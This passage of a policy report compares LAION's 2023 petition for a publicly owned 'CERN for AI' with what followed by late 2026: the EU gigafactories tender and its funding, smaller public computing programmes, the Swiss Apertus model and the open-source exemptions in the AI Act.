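| Minimum accelerators at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power after expansion | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU money per site at opening | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site for expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
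| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The minimums count performance in units of Nvidia's H100, the company's newest data-centre chip when LAION asked for "state-of-the-art" accelerators in March 2023. An expanded large site would match LAION's request almost exactly when measured in H100s. It would also draw about as much power as LAION's machine would have needed.

The tender accepts 75,000 H100-equivalents, and bidders will probably reach that number with fewer, newer chips. If one new chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, 40,000 of them count as 100,000 H100s. The Commission had promised much more in February 2025, when it spoke of 100,000 latest-generation chips. A 2025 draft presentation by EuroHPC JU still defined a gigafactory as a site with more than 100,000 advanced processors.

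The tender also contains a compromise on whether to build in one place or several, the question that divided Jitsev and Schölkopf. A bidder may spread a gigafactory over several places and countries, but at least one site must eventually have 75,000 accelerators. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes one such bid, in which Nokia, Telia and three other companies want to link sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia with a fourth in Sweden.

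### What the public would get

Companies will pay for, own and run the gigafactories. EuroHPC JU puts the investment at €4–5 billion or more per site, close to Schuhmann's higher estimates for LAION's machine. It limits governments to the role of "anchor customer": the EU and the member states promise to buy computing time and pay for it over five years, starting once the gigafactory works. This makes it easier for the companies to borrow but gives the public no share in the gigafactory.

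The EU's payments cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. Member states must at least match them, and guidance that EuroHPC JU issued before the tender applies the same 17% ceiling to their share, so together they can cover at most about a third of that cost. If a third of the cost bought a third of the capacity, the public would get roughly 13,000 of the 40,000 accelerators at a large site when it opens. The actual number is probably lower, because the payments also have to cover electricity, staff and software.

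Some of that time isn't meant for building models. At the large sites, 40% of the first purchase goes to ready-made AI services for public offices and small firms, and at the medium sites it is half. That leaves

40,000 × 1/3 × 60% = 8,000

accelerators for developing AI at each large site. JUPITER, the Jülich supercomputer, already has about 24,000. European researchers would gain capacity from seven new sites, but no single one would at first give them a public machine as large as the one they have.

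Training a very large model also requires many accelerators at once. The companies have to offer public customers a single block of them only "on a best-efforts basis", by mutual agreement and alongside paying customers' work. LAION wanted a machine on which large joint projects had priority.

Users don't have to publish anything either. EuroHPC JU wants companies and public bodies to be sure that their "proprietary AI models" stay under their exclusive control, and the ready-made models offered can be open-source or commercial. For the software that operates the machines, however, bidders are expected to have a European stack working by the fourth year, with as many open-source parts as possible.

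Each gigafactory will have a Public Governance Body. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of preliminary slides, gives one seat to the Commission and one to each national authority that buys computing time. The body must approve major changes in ownership or purpose, and any access for foreign organisations that could threaten European interests. Elected governments would hold these powers indirectly, but the powers concern who controls and uses the machine, not whether a model is safe enough to publish.

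LAION's petition proposed access for "researchers and institutions worldwide". The June slides limit users to "like-minded countries", while the tender opens the sites to users worldwide, subject to screening. The slides also require companies that buy American chips to follow American restrictions on how the chips are used, which is awkward for a project about technological independence.

### Money and deadlines

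The figure in most headlines was €30 billion, of which private investors are supposed to provide €20 billion and governments up to €10 billion. Much less is certain. The EU has committed

4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million = €1 billion

for the opening phase, and member states must add at least as much. The EU's other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, makes the same point about the money and notes that the chips will still come from America.

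About a fifth of the public money is in place. That is enough for 220,000 accelerators across all seven sites, if companies bid and invest as planned. The increase to 600,000 does not have a budget yet, and every site of the size LAION asked for depends on it.

The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved it to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of bids was less serious than it sounds, because companies often submit large bids at the last moment and still had three weeks until the original deadline.

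On 5 November, EuroHPC JU postponed the deadline for the medium sites again, to 4 February 2027. It said member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and commit money.

Companies seem interested. Besides the Nordic-Baltic group, Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers, lists a Spanish-Portuguese bid led by Telefónica and a French one called AION. The French group wants the equivalent of 288,000 H100s, far above the minimum, and its partners include Hugging Face and the public research institute Inria. France has promised to buy €100 million of computing time if a site in France wins, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

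When bidding opened, Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 for the first operations. The winners have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to open the medium sites, which could now be as late as autumn 2028 even without further delays. They then have up to a year to expand the sites once funding arrives. A full-size site will probably not exist before 2029, about six years after LAION's petition.

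### How the sites compare with private ones

By then, 100,000 H100-equivalents will be a modest number. Colossus had 200,000 accelerators in March 2025, and Pilz's group found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months. If that trend has continued, the largest in November 2026 should have the performance of about

200,000 × 2^(20/9) ≈ 930,000

The largest AI supercomputer at the start of 2029 would match about 7 million H100s. That figure is speculative, since a shortage of electricity could slow the trend. But even an expanded large gigafactory would be only about a ninth as powerful as the largest supercomputer estimated for 2026.

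Planned power capacity suggests a similar gap. In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a cluster of more than one gigawatt for 2026, while the tender requires a large site to have 150 megawatts after expansion.

Europe looks stronger in official rankings. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) puts JUPITER among the world's ten most powerful systems and gives 2027 as the expected date for a second European machine of its class, France's Alice Recoque. But that ranking, the TOP500, uses a test designed for scientific computing, and many companies don't enter their AI clusters.

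LAION asked for 100,000 accelerators to stay at the forefront, so a site that reaches this number in 2029 would come too late to serve that purpose. It could still be very useful, because a university group that wants to reproduce or examine a model from a few years earlier doesn't need the world's largest machine.

### Open Future's criticism

Open Future, which had supported LAION's petition, criticised the gigafactories in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (September 2026). It pointed out that the operators will need large customers besides governments. The tender allows these to be "hyperscalers", giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They can run their part of the site themselves, and their services may be exempt from the European rules on control and data that apply to the rest. Europe could then subsidise new capacity for the companies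 whose dominance it wants to reduce.

The tender has some safeguards. Operators must screen all end users, including those of the large customers, and bidders need a plan with dates for attracting more European users. But an operator with billions in debt will find it hard to turn away a customer that can use half the facility's capacity. Open Future's concern seems justified, at least for the first years.

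It also questioned whether European researchers, companies and public bodies will need computing power of this kind and scale at all. Building that capacity in advance pushes European AI towards very large models. The same objection applies to LAION's petition, which assumed that serious work on AI required a machine of that size. If that assumption had proved wrong, a publicly owned facility would at least not have needed commercial customers to survive.

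### Smaller public programmes

Governments have also paid for smaller machines and for access to existing ones.

| Programme | Chips | Money | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | About 24,000 in the largest machine, JUPITER | €2.6 billion for 19 sites | Researchers, start-ups and other firms that apply |
| RAISE, EU | None of its own | €107 million for the pilot | Scientists, through EU research grants |
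| AI Research Resource, UK | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol; about 1,000 Intel chips in Cambridge | £300 million at first | UK researchers and small firms that apply |
| National AI Research Resource pilot, US | No single machine | Federal resources and company donations | US researchers and teachers who apply |
| Alps, Switzerland | More than 10,000 | CHF 20 million grant for the Swiss AI Initiative, besides computing time | Researchers who apply; anyone can download its main language model |

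RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is the other EU project that could be compared to CERN. In July 2024, von der Leyen promised a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does, and the Commission launched the RAISE pilot in November 2025. It connects scientists with computing power, data and funding. Like CERN, it brings together researchers from many countries, but it has no large shared machine.

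The British programme comes closest to LAION's idea of attaching safety research to public computing, though LAION wanted something larger and more open. When the government founded its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2023, it promised the institute's researchers priority access to the AI Research Resource.

The American pilot began in January 2024 and depends partly on computing time donated by companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. An expert group set up by the government had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. The donations help researchers, but they don't provide the independence from Microsoft that LAION wanted.

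### Apertus

The best example of the kind of open model LAION wanted came from Switzerland, which wasn't among the countries the petition addressed. In September 2025, the technical universities in Lausanne and Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on the Alps supercomputer with about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages.

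They published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions and the means to reconstruct the training data, under a licence that allows commercial use. The release meets LAION's definition of open source.

A common rule of thumb puts the computation for such a model at six operations per parameter and token. For the larger version that gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

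operations, about a third of what models of GPT-4's generation needed. A country of nine million people could thus train a fully open model within reach of GPT-4's scale, on a machine with about a tenth of the accelerators LAION asked for. It took two and a half years longer than OpenAI, and by then the leading companies had far more capable models.

Apertus supports LAION's belief that public institutions will publish everything when they control the supercomputer, but it weakens the claim that they need 100,000 accelerators to do so. Competing with the leading AI developers is a separate aim that would require that many.

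### What the AI Act exempts

LAION had more success with the law. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, with several exemptions for open source.

Article 2 exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences from the whole Act. But the Act still applies if a system does something it prohibits, has a high-risk use such as selecting job applicants, or falls under the transparency rules, for example as a chatbot or a generator of fake video.

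Article 53 deals with general-purpose models, the Act's term for what LAION called foundation models. Developers must normally write technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on their models. Open-source developers are exempt from both duties, but they must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

This exemption ends for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations of training. Their developers must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether it is open or closed. (Protection against theft makes little sense once anyone can download the weights, but it matters until then.)

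Apertus stays below the threshold. The open copy of GPT-4 that LAION wanted to build first would probably have needed about twice the threshold amount of computation. Training has since become more efficient, and DeepSeek-V3 also stays well below the threshold. For now, a developer can therefore keep the exemption when publishing a model that beats GPT-4, but not when publishing one near the frontier.

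The Act also defines openness more loosely than LAION does. A developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but not the training data or code, so many open-weight models that LAION wouldn't call open source qualify. The licence must let anyone use, change and distribute the model. Meta's Llama licence would not qualify because it makes the largest companies ask for permission.

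Charging money can end the exemption too. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, excludes components that their developers sell or "otherwise monetise". Commission guidelines of July 2025 allow optional paid services alongside a model that anyone can use freely. That should suit the kind of start-up LAION's founders had described to Hahn.

The EU's AI Act largely meets the first of the three demands in LAION's April 2023 letter, that open-source research must be able to comply. It also meets most of the second, since it doesn't treat every foundation model as high-risk and has stricter rules only for the largest. However, it uses the term "general purpose AI" throughout, despite LAION's objection. The EU didn't address the third demand, for supercomputers, until the gigafactories.

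### The joint paper of July 2023

In July 2023, LAION signed a more detailed paper with GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons and Open Future. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* focuses on the European Parliament's draft, which exempted open-source components but not foundation models.

The six organisations explained why volunteers could not comply with some of the proposed rules. A quality management system needs staff who know both the law and the technology. Developers who borrow time on someone else's computer can't accurately measure the energy they use. The draft also required developers to keep documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI, which had released well-known language models, had operated for nearly three years before becoming a legal entity.

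Their five recommendations did fairly well:

- **Define AI components.** The Act has no formal definition, but a recital explains that open-source components can include software, data and models.
- **Leave collaborative development alone.** The exemption for open-source systems covers much of this, and the recital on monetisation adds that putting a component in an open repository doesn't in itself count as making money from it.
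- **Support an AI Office.** The Commission set one up in 2024, and it now supervises general-purpose models.
- **Allow limited tests in the real world.** The Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. The signers had warned that this would hinder researchers who put a trial version online to find its weaknesses.
- **Make the rules for foundation models proportionate.** The signers suggested basic duties for all such models and stricter ones for commercial models or those above a threshold, which the AI Office would review. The Act has two similar levels, and the Commission can change the threshold.

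On the last point, the law requires less of small open developers than the signers had offered. The signers were willing to accept technical documentation and risk assessment for every foundation model in use, but the Act requires neither for an open-source model below the threshold.

They also conceded that openness and transparency alone would not ensure good outcomes, so AI needed regulation. LAION took a quite different position in its letter that September, calling for rules on applications rather than the underlying technology. Open Future had already disagreed with that position in May, when Zuzanna Warso argued in its *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023) that foundation models carry risks that nobody can fully deal with at the level of applications. The final Act is closer to her view because it places duties on the developers of the largest models.

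### LAION's demands scored

Governments have fully met none of the petition's six main demands and partly met five.

| Demand | Closest result by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100,000 accelerators | Three EU sites of this size planned, with expansion money uncertain | Partly met |
| Public ownership | Companies will own the gigafactories; publicly owned machines are much smaller | Unmet |
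| International membership | 18 EU countries have agreed to buy computing time together; the US, UK, Canada and Australia have not joined | Partly met |
| Open models | Apertus; gigafactory users may keep their models private | Partly met |
| Safety laboratories | A British institute with priority access to public computing; none among the minimum requirements for gigafactories | Partly met |
| Democratic oversight | Government representatives with power over ownership, purpose and some foreign access | Partly met |

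The score for scale is generous, because it counts machines that nobody has started to build under this tender. If only working machines counted, the demand would be unmet, since JUPITER has about a quarter of the accelerators LAION asked for. A stricter reading also seems right for ownership, because governments owned supercomputers long before 2023 and LAION's volunteers had used them. The petition asked for one large enough to compete with the companies.

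The results are also scattered. LAION wanted large-scale computing, openness and safety research in one institution, so that safety researchers could study the largest models from the inside. Instead, Europe is planning large-scale computing, Switzerland has published an open model, and Britain has a safety institute.

### Resemblance and influence

No known official document credits LAION with any of this. The Commission's February 2025 announcement used LAION's comparison and its number but did not mention the petition.

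The "CERN for AI" idea and the figure of 100,000 chips both have simpler explanations than LAION's petition. People had been calling for a "CERN for AI" since 2017, and CLAIRE had worked the idea out for Europe in 2018. The European Commission described 100,000 chips as about four times what its new AI factories would have, and the tender still defines a gigafactory as three to four times the size of JUPITER. Four times JUPITER's 24,000 chips is 96,000, so officials could have reached LAION's figure without reading the petition.

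Plans for the British and American programmes predate LAION's petition. Britain announced its AI Research Resource in the budget of 15 March 2023, two weeks before the petition opened, and the American expert group had published its plan that January.

LAION more plausibly influenced the AI Act. It wrote to members of Parliament while they were working on the text, and the joint paper recommended a structure close to the final one. But Parliament was already planning an exemption for open-source components when LAION sent its April letter. France, Germany and the French company Mistral later pressed for lighter rules on foundation models too, and they had far more influence in the negotiations. LAION was probably one of many parties that helped extend the exemption to foundation models.

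LAION's later conduct suggests that it didn't consider its demand for computing power met. In November 2025, nine months after von der Leyen's announcement, LAION and all its partners from the joint paper except GitHub were among the 45 organisations behind Mozilla's open letter *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty*. The letter was addressed to von der Leyen, French President Emmanuel Macron and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz. Among other things, the organisations asked governments to reserve publicly funded computing capacity for open-source AI and to make access "unbureaucratic".

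This request was much smaller than the petition's, since LAION now wanted a dependable share of the machines governments were already paying for rather than a facility of its own. The gigafactory tender doesn't guarantee such a share either. EuroHPC JU's guidance lets each member state decide how to use the computing time it buys, so a country could give open-source researchers all of that time or none of it.
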